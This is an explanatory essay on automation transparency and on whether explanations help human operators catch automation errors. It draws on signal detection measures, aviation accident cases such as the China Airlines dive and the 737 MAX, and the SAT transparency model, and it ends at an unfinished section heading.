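# Automation transparency and whether explanations help operators catch errors

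## What counts as catching an automation's error?

Automation means a machine doing work that a person used to do. Usually a person still supervises the machine or decides whether to act on its advice, and this person is usually called the operator. A pilot watches the autopilot, a ship's officer watches the navigation system, and a dermatologist looks at a mole alongside a computer's diagnosis, each partly in case the machine gets it wrong. The European Union's AI Act calls for this kind of human oversight in high-stakes uses, but the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that putting a human into the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

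Some automation acts, as an autopilot does when it steers until somebody takes over, and the operator has to watch for errors and step in. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Other automation only advises. It proposes a diagnosis or a loan decision, and nothing happens until the operator decides. The two jobs have the same logic, because letting an autopilot continue amounts to accepting its choice and taking the controls amounts to rejecting it. Even silence can work as advice, since a quiet alarm implies that all is well. But advice is much easier to study, because each case has a question, an answer and a decision that a researcher can score.

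In a lecture hosted by NASA, the lecturers said that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater trouble when it fails. They thought transparency, the display of what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, could improve people's response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation. An explanation is the part of this display that gives reasons for a particular output. Testing whether transparency helps requires a definition of a caught error, and the obvious definitions are misleading.

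### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Caught error |

Reliance is acting on a system's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that people often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. Lee and See cite the Royal Majesty as a case of misuse and paper mills as a case of disuse, because some mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

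The table leaves out what the operator thought before seeing the advice. Suppose a doctor has already decided that a mole is harmless and the computer then gives the same verdict. She "accepts" the advice, but she would have done the same without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore defines its outcomes only for cases where the person and the system first disagree. If the person was right and the advice wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (overreliance). If she was wrong and the advice right, she can switch (correct reliance on the AI) or keep her wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). To observe any of this, an experimenter has to collect an answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them did so. The procedure is slightly artificial, since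 at work the advice is often on the screen from the start. Committing to an answer first may also make people defend it more stubbornly.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are two accounts of how operators come to overrely on automation, and writers often don't distinguish clearly between them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias broadly, as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. They divide its effects into errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction.

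According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found that when automation first fails after a long run of good performance, wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency.

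*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) draws a further distinction that is more useful for thinking about explanations. In the weak form of automation bias, which resembles complacency, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily at hand. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Two cases that Kahn and colleagues describe seem to illustrate these forms. The weak form appears in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, was watching a film. The strong form appears in the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and people kept trusting its figures despite substantial evidence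 against them. A better display might have drawn the driver's eyes back to the road, but it is harder to see how another display would have helped at the Post Office, where people did not take the contrary evidence seriously.

The weak form is a failure to verify advice, meaning to check it against other evidence. An operator who verifies nothing will still catch some errors if she rejects advice often enough, and she will catch every error if she rejects all of it. A count of caught errors is therefore not a sufficient measure on its own.

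### Discrimination and readiness to accept

An operator's response to advice depends on both discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a general readiness to accept advice. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying judgements under uncertainty, separates the two.

In one model of the operator's judgement, each piece of advice leaves an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but some wrong advice looks excellent and some right advice looks odd. The model represents the impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes this measure for people working with automated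 aids. The operator accepts any advice that leaves an impression above a chosen cut-off, and the position of that cut-off is the criterion.

Neither curve is visible, but two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas, which assume that the two curves are equally wide:

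d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

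The labels can be confusing because a "false alarm" here is an error the operator missed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight, treating it as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, and it is just as natural to call a detected error a hit. Switching the labels leaves d′ unchanged and only flips the sign of c.

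Berger and colleagues applied the measures to ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. They counted only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and switched to the AI's in the other 20%. These pooled averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly +0.63. People were poor at telling when to switch and leaned towards not switching, unlike the passive operator that the accident stories suggest.

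Comparing such rates across studies requires caution because some include cases where the person already agreed with the advice, while others cover only disagreements. Including the cases of prior agreement can make the same operator look much more willing to accept advice.

### A worked example

A hypothetical operator decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice that is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two answers, rejecting wrong advice always means choosing the right one. She first decides the cases without explanations, then a comparable set with them.

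| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (errors caught) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.90 |

Without explanations, she accepts 64 right answers and catches 10 errors, so she makes 74 correct decisions, and her d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.5) = 0.84. With explanations, she accepts 72 right answers and catches 6 errors, so she makes 78 correct decisions, and her d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.7) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76.

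So she made four more correct decisions but caught four fewer errors, and she became slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped. If her d′ had stayed at 0.84 while her acceptance of right advice rose to 90%, she would have accepted about 67% of the wrong advice and caught between six and seven errors. Her greater readiness to accept advice therefore accounts for more than three of the four fewer catches, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest.

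### Why accuracy can rise while error catching falls

Accuracy can go up because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. Her acceptance of right advice rose by 10 percentage points across 80 cases, a gain of eight correct decisions. Her acceptance of wrong advice rose by 20 points, but across only 20 cases, a loss of four. If the advice had been right in only 60 of the 100 cases, the same rates would have lowered her correct decisions from 68 to 66. Whether the same change in behaviour raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on how often the advice is right.

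In the extreme case, an operator who accepts everything gets 80 cases right, more than in either column, but catches no errors.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The explanations spared the invented operator eight needless rejections but let through four more errors, so they leave her worse off if an accepted error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. Signal detection theory formalises this trade-off as a criterion, or cut-off, that maximises the expected payoff. With a d′ of 0.84 and equally harmful mistakes, the best cut-off has her accept about 98% of right advice and 89% of wrong advice. She then catches two errors and gets between 80 and 81 cases right, barely better than accepting everything. If an accepted error does four times as much harm as a needless rejection, the best cut-off has her catch about 13 of the 20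 errors but also reject about 27 pieces of good advice. Changing the cut-off only trades one kind of mistake for the other, so she needs a higher d′ to catch more errors without rejecting more good advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the four-outcome table on related grounds. Without explanations, the invented operator made 74 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 she would have made by always accepting the AI's advice, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she also accepted ten pieces of wrong advice, which the table counts as relying too much. They resolve this contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers, the person's own and the AI's. They divide any shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom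 overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They also object that the table treats every mistake alike, although following advice that was very likely right but happened to be wrong is hardly a lapse. The objection is fair when assessing the operator's judgement, but the plain count still matters to an airline or a hospital that wants to know how many errors get through.

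The share of advice that people follow is no better than accuracy as a measure of whether they catch errors. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if advice is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of it, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. In their pilot study, 121 people judged loan applications with advice that was wrong in 4 of 12 cases. People who also saw the predicted financial outcome of each option followed the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. Jakubik and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

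### Why trust ratings do not settle it

Many experiments also ask participants how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude rather than a behavior like reliance, and it doesn't show whether an operator can spot a bad recommendation. As Raees and Papangelis note, an operator may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with her.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who worked with AI support rated how they related to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Higher ratings were weakly correlated with both higher accuracy (0.26) and more overreliance (0.22), accounting for about 7% of the variation in accuracy and 5% of the variation in overreliance. If the invented operator fit this pattern and came to trust the system more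 once it gave explanations, her rating would rise along with both her accuracy and the number of errors she let through.

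## What did Woods mean by strong, silent automation?

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), David Woods and Nadine Sarter described cockpit automation that was strong, because it had the authority to act by itself, but sometimes silent, because it gave pilots little usable feedback. It was also hard to direct when time was short. They drew on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who had looked at similar accidents a decade earlier and disagreed with the common complaint that aircraft had too much automation.

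### Too much automation or too little feedback?

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the automation of the day was at an awkward middle level. It could take over people's work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation, and it did not keep the crew informed as a colleague would. A pilot who flies by hand compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, corrects the difference, and feels in the controls how much correction the aircraft needs. An autopilot makes the same comparison and correction, but the pilot no longer feels how much correction is needed, and so is what engineers call out of the loop.

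His clearest case comes from a captain's voluntary report to NASA's incident database in 1987. Soon after a three-engine jet levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, and the second officer came back to report a large fuel leak. The aircraft was by then about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the wings level, so the flight had seemed normal.

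Any of the three men could have seen the wheel move. But when researchers informally re-created the incident in a full-motion simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report on the original. That was only one crew, but it suggests that the original crew was not unusually careless.

The fuel leak is hard to classify as a case of right or wrong advice. The autopilot correctly turned the wheel to balance the aircraft, but its success hid a fault elsewhere that the crew needed to catch.

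Norman then imagined two captains, one who hands control to the autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer, who flies by hand. Either way, the captain is no longer flying the plane. But the first officer would probably remark that he was having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. The remark could help even if he didn't know the answer. In the real incident, the second officer didn't understand the fuel reading, but mentioning it was enough to start the search that found the leak.

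People can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing its captain. The first officer had told him that the approach was too low and got no reply, but the captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely replied to anything and often flew low. This time he was incapacitated and may already have been dead. The first officer, a recent hire, did not take over. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground. Neither case involved automation, which for Norman showed that the problem was the lack of feedback. The cases also show that some real crews communicate no better than an autopilot, unlike the good first officer Norman imagined.

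### The China Airlines dive

In the most dramatic of the three cases, a China Airlines 747 lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. According to Norman, the crew was unaware of the developing problem while the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet before the captain recovered it.

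According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the crew knew about the engine, which complicates the case. The flight engineer saw that it was not responding and told the captain that it had flamed out. The crew seem to have missed how much the autopilot was doing to keep the wings level. At 10:12:30 it was holding the control wheel about 7 degrees to the left. By 10:13:43 the wheel had reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could command, and the aircraft began rolling slowly to the right. Fifty seconds later it was banked 23 degrees to the right, and 17 seconds after that, 64 degrees.

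Meanwhile, the captain was trying to stop the loss of airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. He had not used the rudder, which normally counteracts a dead engine and which this autopilot did not control. The first officer told him that the airspeed was falling and later that the aircraft was banking to the right, but by then the autopilot had reached the limit of its control. The aircraft then entered cloud. The attitude indicators, which show an aircraft's tilt, were probably working throughout, but the pilots saw them spin and concluded that they had failed.

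The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, while Norman blamed the design. The facts support both readings. A message that the autopilot was nearing its limit would have come almost a minute before the bank reached 23 degrees and might well have saved the situation. But better feedback can't help a crew that disbelieves correct instruments, as this one did once it was in the cloud.

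Norman thought designers left the feedback out because the automation itself does not need it. A designer who has to build a device that holds the wings level is finished once it does so. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual amounts of correction, but nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise whatever different anomaly came next and mention it in a natural way. Alarms were a poor substitute, because each instrument had its own threshold and buzzer, and pilots found them irritating and unreliable.

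### Automation surprises

Besides using accident reports, incident reports and surveys, Woods and Sarter talked to pilots, instructors and training managers, and watched crews fly full missions in simulators. They summed up the pilots' view in a list of questions, extending an earlier list by the researcher Earl Wiener. Pilots ask what the automation is doing now, what it will do next, how they got into this mode, and how to stop it.

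A mode is a setting that determines which rule the automation follows. An autopilot may hold an altitude in one mode and descend at a chosen rate in another. A pilot who thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another can enter a sensible command and get the wrong result. Some systems also change mode without a direct instruction, because of how their software interprets the pilot's earlier inputs and the flight conditions.

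The result is what Woods and Sarter call an automation surprise, a situation in which the automation does something that the crew did not expect, or fails to do something that they did. It starts with a gap between what the crew thinks the system will do and what it will actually do. Surprises are likeliest when three conditions come together:

- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew;
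- the crew has an incomplete understanding of how the automation works in different situations;
- the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The automation's strength accounts for the first condition and its silence for the third. The second depends largely on training, which has limits. Airlines were cutting training time as the systems became more complicated, and some taught only a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

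Crews generally discovered the gap when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent or failing to level off at its target altitude, rather than from displays that showed the automation's state. The crew then catches the error only after it has affected the flight, and sometimes too late to recover. A four-outcome table would count early and late catches the same way, which is reasonable for a loan decision but not for a flight, where a late catch may not prevent a crash.

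Most surprises end harmlessly because pilots are good at recovering from them. But in a few cases, a minor problem grows through a series of small misunderstandings until the aircraft is in danger, which is the "going sour" accident of the title. The crew also has more to monitor and discuss as trouble grows, so a display that is hard to interpret takes the most effort when they are busiest.

### Observability is more than available data

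In the fuel leak, the wheel was in plain view, so a reviewer could truthfully say that the crew had all the data they needed. Woods and Sarter treat such remarks as a symptom of a problem, because reviewers who know the outcome also know which piece of data mattered. They distinguish data availability, which means only that the data are present somewhere, from observability, which is lower the more mental work the operator must do to extract meaning from the data. Their critical test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

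Woods and Sarter's example of a display that fails is the flight mode annunciation, a set of brief indications on the pilot's main screen. It shows which modes are active, but as one pilot put it, changes can sneak in unless you stare at it. Telling pilots to look harder generally did not work, and Woods and Sarter doubted that small improvements to the indications would help either.

They wanted displays with three properties. The displays should be transition-oriented, giving better feedback about events and changes than a label showing the current mode, which is easy to overlook when it changes. They should be future-oriented, showing what should happen next and when, so that the crew can notice that a descent isn't coming before the aircraft passes the point where it should begin. And they should be pattern-based, so that a pilot can spot something abnormal at a glance without reading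 and mentally combining several numbers.

The moving map shows the aircraft's position and planned route in one picture, which makes a route that leads the wrong way easy to spot. Woods and Sarter thought pilots needed a similar display for climbs and descents, probably a side view of the flight path. They thought it would be much harder to design because it has to represent changes in altitude and time as well as position.

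Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, gives a longer list of what the interface should convey about the systems that control an aircraft's flight path: the automation's state and current targets, its limits in reaching those targets, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its actions are reasonable in the wider situation, and how the crew can intervene. Most of this information would have been useful over the Pacific in 1985, particularly whether the automation was approaching a boundary.

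### Feedback that says too much

More feedback is not always better. An autopilot could sound a tone whenever it adjusted the aircraft's trim, the setting that balances the aircraft so that it holds its attitude, but it adjusts trim all the time. Woods and Sarter warn that such a tone might give pilots too much feedback, and that they would want to silence it in a difficult moment. Designers also tend to set single-threshold alarms to go off either too early, which produces nuisance warnings, or too late to be useful.

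Woods and Sarter wanted automation to behave more like Norman's talkative first officer. It should signal when it is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when two agents are competing for control of the same surface. The signal should grow in stages as the trouble grows. It is hard to decide what counts as extreme in turbulence, or how loud a signal should be when the crew is busy with something more urgent. Woods and Sarter did not claim to have the answers and proposed testing prototypes with crews. But they were sure that adding an alarm after each accident would make matters worse, because every new alarm competes with the others for attention.

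Later evidence supports this worry. In his lecture slides *Risks Out-of-Control*, Woods (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Too many alerts can obscure the cue a crew needs, and false alerts can lead crews to take the wrong action. In signal detection theory, lowering every alarm's threshold shifts the criterion without raising sensitivity (d′).

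### Directability

Woods and Sarter point out that seeing exactly what the automation is doing and why it is wrong does little to help a crew if all they can do is take over the whole task. They would have to choose between letting the machine do the entire job badly and flying by hand in a deteriorating situation, without the tools that the automation normally provides.

Directability is how easily an operator can redirect a system without taking over the whole task. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name observability and directability as two basic requirements and say that designers have to build in both from the beginning. A directable route planner, for example, would let a dispatcher rule out one airport and have the software recalculate the rest of the plan. With only "accept" and "reject" options, she would have to reject the plan and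 draw up a new one by hand.

The distinction matters for experiments because many studies of AI advice give people only those two options. These studies measure whether people can spot bad advice, but not whether they could have repaired it. What looks like overreliance can also come from poor directability. Pilots told Woods and Sarter about colleagues who kept trying to make a mode work when they should have switched to a simpler one. Those colleagues had noticed the problem but were still trying to get the automation to do what they had programmed.

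### The 737 MAX

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, to show that the old pattern persists in modern aircraft. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down as designed, even though the nose was not too high.

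MCAS was strong. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, with about twice the effect of the pilot's own input, and faster than pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. It could stop after ten seconds, but it started again five seconds later as long as the false reading continued.

It was also silent. The pilots of the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it by name. Nothing in the cockpit identified it as the cause of the dive. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and according to Dekker and Woods, the US aviation regulator learned this only after the first crash.

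By the time of the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, pilots had a recommended procedure for the problem, which was to switch off the electric trim and turn the stabiliser with a manual wheel. But the aircraft was diving so fast that the crew could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. Their only remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The two crashes therefore illustrate somewhat different faults. Better feedback might have saved the first crew, who had no way of knowing what they were fighting. The second crew knew about MCAS, but the design left them no effective way to overrule it.

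### What designers said in reply

Designers responded to pilots' complaints in the 1990s by saying that the system had performed as designed. Some blamed erratic human behaviour, or said the pilots were too old or too set in their ways for modern technology. Others said that they had built what the customer ordered, or that cost, deadlines and compatibility with older aircraft had limited their choices. Woods and Sarter accepted that some of these constraints were real.

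They rejected the idea that an accident must be the fault of either the machine or the person. A mode error takes both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. They also didn't want to replace "pilot error" with "designer error", since designers too work under pressures that make certain mistakes likely. Whether a system can be said to have worked as designed also depends on what one counts as part of it. Dekker and Woods note that many people could say the automation on the 737 MAX had not failed because they counted only the control software, and treated the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening as separate.

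A better objection is that the 737 MAX had a simple engineering fault with a simple fix. If MCAS had compared its two sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, both crashes would probably have been avoided, with no change to the displays and no need for the pilots to diagnose anything. This seems right for these two accidents. Dekker and Woods agree that standard methods for handling faulty sensors existed, but they reply that such fixes come one system at a time, usually after an accident, while the general problem remains. Designers cannot foresee every way a system's model of the world may be wrong, so somebody has to be able to recognise an unforeseen failure and step in.

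That reply justifies giving supervisors good feedback as well as good sensors, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between them. An airline with a limited budget might prevent more deaths by adding redundant sensors than by redesigning its displays, and two crashes with the same cause aren't enough evidence to determine which would prevent more.

### What accident cases can prove

Accident cases can show, without a laboratory study, that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it unfolds. The fuel leak shows that an autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it, and the 737 MAX shows that a crew can fail to overcome a system it has never heard of. Cases also supply realistic situations to test. An experimenter who has never read an accident report may invent failures that are much easier to spot than real ones.

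They are much weaker evidence of how common a failure is. According to Fortune (2018), airline disasters have become increasingly rare as planemakers have added automation, while automation-related crashes make up a growing share of those that remain. A growing share is what one would expect if automation prevented other kinds of crash. Suppose an airline industry has 20 crashes a decade, 4 of them related to automation, and better automation then cuts the other 16 to 4. The share related to automation rises from 20% to 50%, although there are still only 4 such crashes and the total has fallen from 20 to 8.

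Incident reports cover many more events, including those that ended well. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 incidents from NASA's reporting system and found that pilots often didn't adequately understand complex systems and that the systems often lacked transparency. Even so, accident rates were falling and pilots mostly viewed automation favourably. But these reports are voluntary, and a crew can report only what it noticed. If an autopilot compensates for a small leak all the way to the destination and nobody looks at the wheel, no report is likely to mention it.

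Accident investigations also document pilots who trusted automation that was wrong, but rarely pilots who disconnected automation that was right, since that seldom causes a crash. Researchers need the rates of both errors to calculate d′, so they cannot use accident files to determine whether a new display would make crews better at recognising bad automation or merely quicker to switch it off. Nor can they determine what the same crew would have done with a different display. Norman recognised this gap and planned a formal experiment on his two imaginary captains. Woods and Sarter's simulator studies come closer to filling it, because the researchers watched breakdowns as they happened instead of reconstructing them from wreckage, but the studies mainly showed what goes wrong with existing displays.

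### Feedback about behaviour and reasons for advice

All these writers ask mostly for feedback about behaviour. They want the pilot to see what the automation is doing, how close it is to its limits and what it will do next, and then to compare this with the state of the aircraft and the plan for the flight. This comparison is a form of verification, and it works even if the pilot does not know why the software is behaving as it is. The first officer who wonders aloud why he keeps correcting to the left, for example, gives feedback without an explanation.

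In many later experiments, a participant instead receives a piece of advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan, along with the reasons for it, and decides whether to accept it. There is often no continuing behaviour to watch, and the reasons come from the same system as the advice. Those reasons can be coherent and still rest on a false premise, just as MCAS's actions made sense given its faulty sensor reading.

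The two kinds of information overlap. Pilots also asked why the automation had done something, and models of transparency such as the SAT (Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency) model include reasons as well as behaviour. But a pilot's "why" often has a short, checkable answer, such as the name of the mode the system has entered. If reasons for a loan decision fail to help people spot bad advice, that is weak evidence about whether a side view of the flight path would help a crew notice a missed descent, and a successful flight display is no evidence that explanations of loan decisions work. Woods seems to expect little from explanations alone. His 2025 slides, which extend the argument to AI agents, include a study in which AI assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as the difficulty of the problems varied, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of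 people and machine.

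## What do transparency models ask a machine to show?

Transparency models list what a display should contain to answer questions like those Woods and Sarter's pilots asked. The most influential is the SAT model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory built for operators who supervise robots and planning software. It is based on a theory about what people need to know.

### Situation awareness

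Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of a changing situation. In 1995 Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, divided it into three levels. A person first perceives the basic elements of the situation, then understands what they mean together, and finally predicts what will happen in the near future.

In the fuel leak that Norman described, the second officer perceived that the fuel quantity in tank 3 was falling. Understanding would have meant realising that the tank was leaking, since no engine was drawing from it. Projection would have meant foreseeing that the aircraft might become too unbalanced for the autopilot to hold level. Each level builds on the one before, because a crew that hasn't noticed the falling reading can't work out what it means.

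### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied this scheme to displays for supervising agents, meaning software or robots that pursue goals with some independence. They sorted what an agent should show into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and opportunities that went into the plan.
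- Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Level 1 of the SAT model supports the operator's perception, Level 2 supports understanding and Level 3 supports projection. The SAT levels cover only the agent, whereas Endsley's cover the whole situation, so an operator could know everything about the agent's plan and still miss something important about the mission.

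Unlike Endsley's levels, these also don't have to be cumulative. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, which are Levels 1 and 3. But experimenters have usually added the levels in order, so a result for "Level 3" normally applies to all three together.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities.

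### One recommendation at three levels

Suppose a guard reports an intruder near the east gate of a military base at night. Planning software recommends sending ground vehicle 2 to look, although vehicle 1 is closer. The example is invented, but the software's display is based partly on IMPACT, a prototype for supervising several unmanned vehicles that Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) describe in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*.

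| Display | What it adds | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Vehicle 2's position, speed and fuel, and its route to the east gate by the north road | Whether the software has the right gate, whether vehicle 2 is free, and whether the route crosses ground she knows to be closed |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Vehicle 1 has no night camera; the software ranks cameras above speed and fuel; it ruled out the shorter south road because of flooding | Whether vehicle 1 really lacks the camera, whether the job needs one, and whether the south road is still flooded |
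| Levels 1 to 3 | Arrival in 9 to 12 minutes with enough fuel to return; the state of the road by the gate is unknown, and the software assumes that vehicle 2 can pass | Whether 12 minutes is soon enough, what the guard says about the road, and, once vehicle 2 leaves, whether its progress matches the prediction |

With Level 1 alone, the recommendation to send a farther vehicle looks odd, and the operator may overrule it and send the nearer one, which can't see in the dark. Level 2 should prevent this underreliance. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle could arrive and its opacity shows how well it suits the task, so an operator could see at a glance why the nearest vehicle was a poor choice.

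Level 2 can also expose wrong advice. If technicians fitted vehicle 1 with a night camera that afternoon and nobody updated the software's records, an operator who knows about the camera will see that the stated reason is false. An operator who doesn't will probably find the reason convincing, and may be more willing to accept the wrong advice than if the display had given no reason.

Level 3 lets her keep checking the plan after she has accepted it. If vehicle 2 should be halfway to the gate after five minutes and isn't, she knows something is wrong well before the 12 minutes are up. Woods and Sarter asked for future-oriented displays for much the same reason.

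In practice, facts don't fit into levels as neatly as in the table. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe criticise the SAT model for ambiguous content and weak conceptual foundations. They found that designers had put the same kind of content at different levels, even within the laboratory that created the model. Symbols vary too. A faint vehicle icon means "unsuitable" in the design described above and "uncertain" in a version of the IMPACT display. Two experiments that each compare Level 2 with Level 1 may therefore be testing different things.

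### What the model predicts

Chen and colleagues say they don't expect transparency to increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, trust should fall, and if the agent is reliable, trust should be high. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), adds that operators may come to trust a less reliable agent more when it shows them where it is uncertain, because they learn that it can recognise its own limits. Both predictions are plausible, but together they mean that the model could fit either a rise or a fall in average trust. A useful test has to compare trust in reliable and unreliable agents, or in right and wrong advice.

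The prediction about workload is also imprecise. Workload should rise because operators have more to read, but the software can offset this by calculating some things for them, such as the chance of success, and by combining information in one graphic. Chen and colleagues left the net effect as a question for experiments.

Transparency models are much clearer about wrong advice. A transparent display should help operators accept the automation's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, both at high rates. In signal detection terms, it should raise d′, not just shift the criterion. Such a display might lead the hypothetical operator in the earlier example to accept 90% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice, raising her d′ from 0.84 to about 1.8. Experiments in simulated control tasks have only partly supported this prediction.

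Their table of outcomes also has a fifth row, which a simple accept-or-reject table lacks, for an operator who correctly rejects wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong choice. At the east gate, she might realise that vehicle 2 is a bad choice and send vehicle 3, which has too little fuel. This mistake can't show up in an experiment with only two options.

According to the model, transparency improves decisions by adjusting trust. The display gives the operator an accurate idea of the agent's reliability, she adjusts her trust to match, and she then uses or overrides the agent appropriately. Skraaning and colleagues object that trust has many sources besides displayed information, and that transparency can have effects other than adjusting trust. The night camera example supports them, since an operator who knows about the new camera can reject the recommendation for that reason and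 still trust the software as much as before.

### Purpose, process and performance

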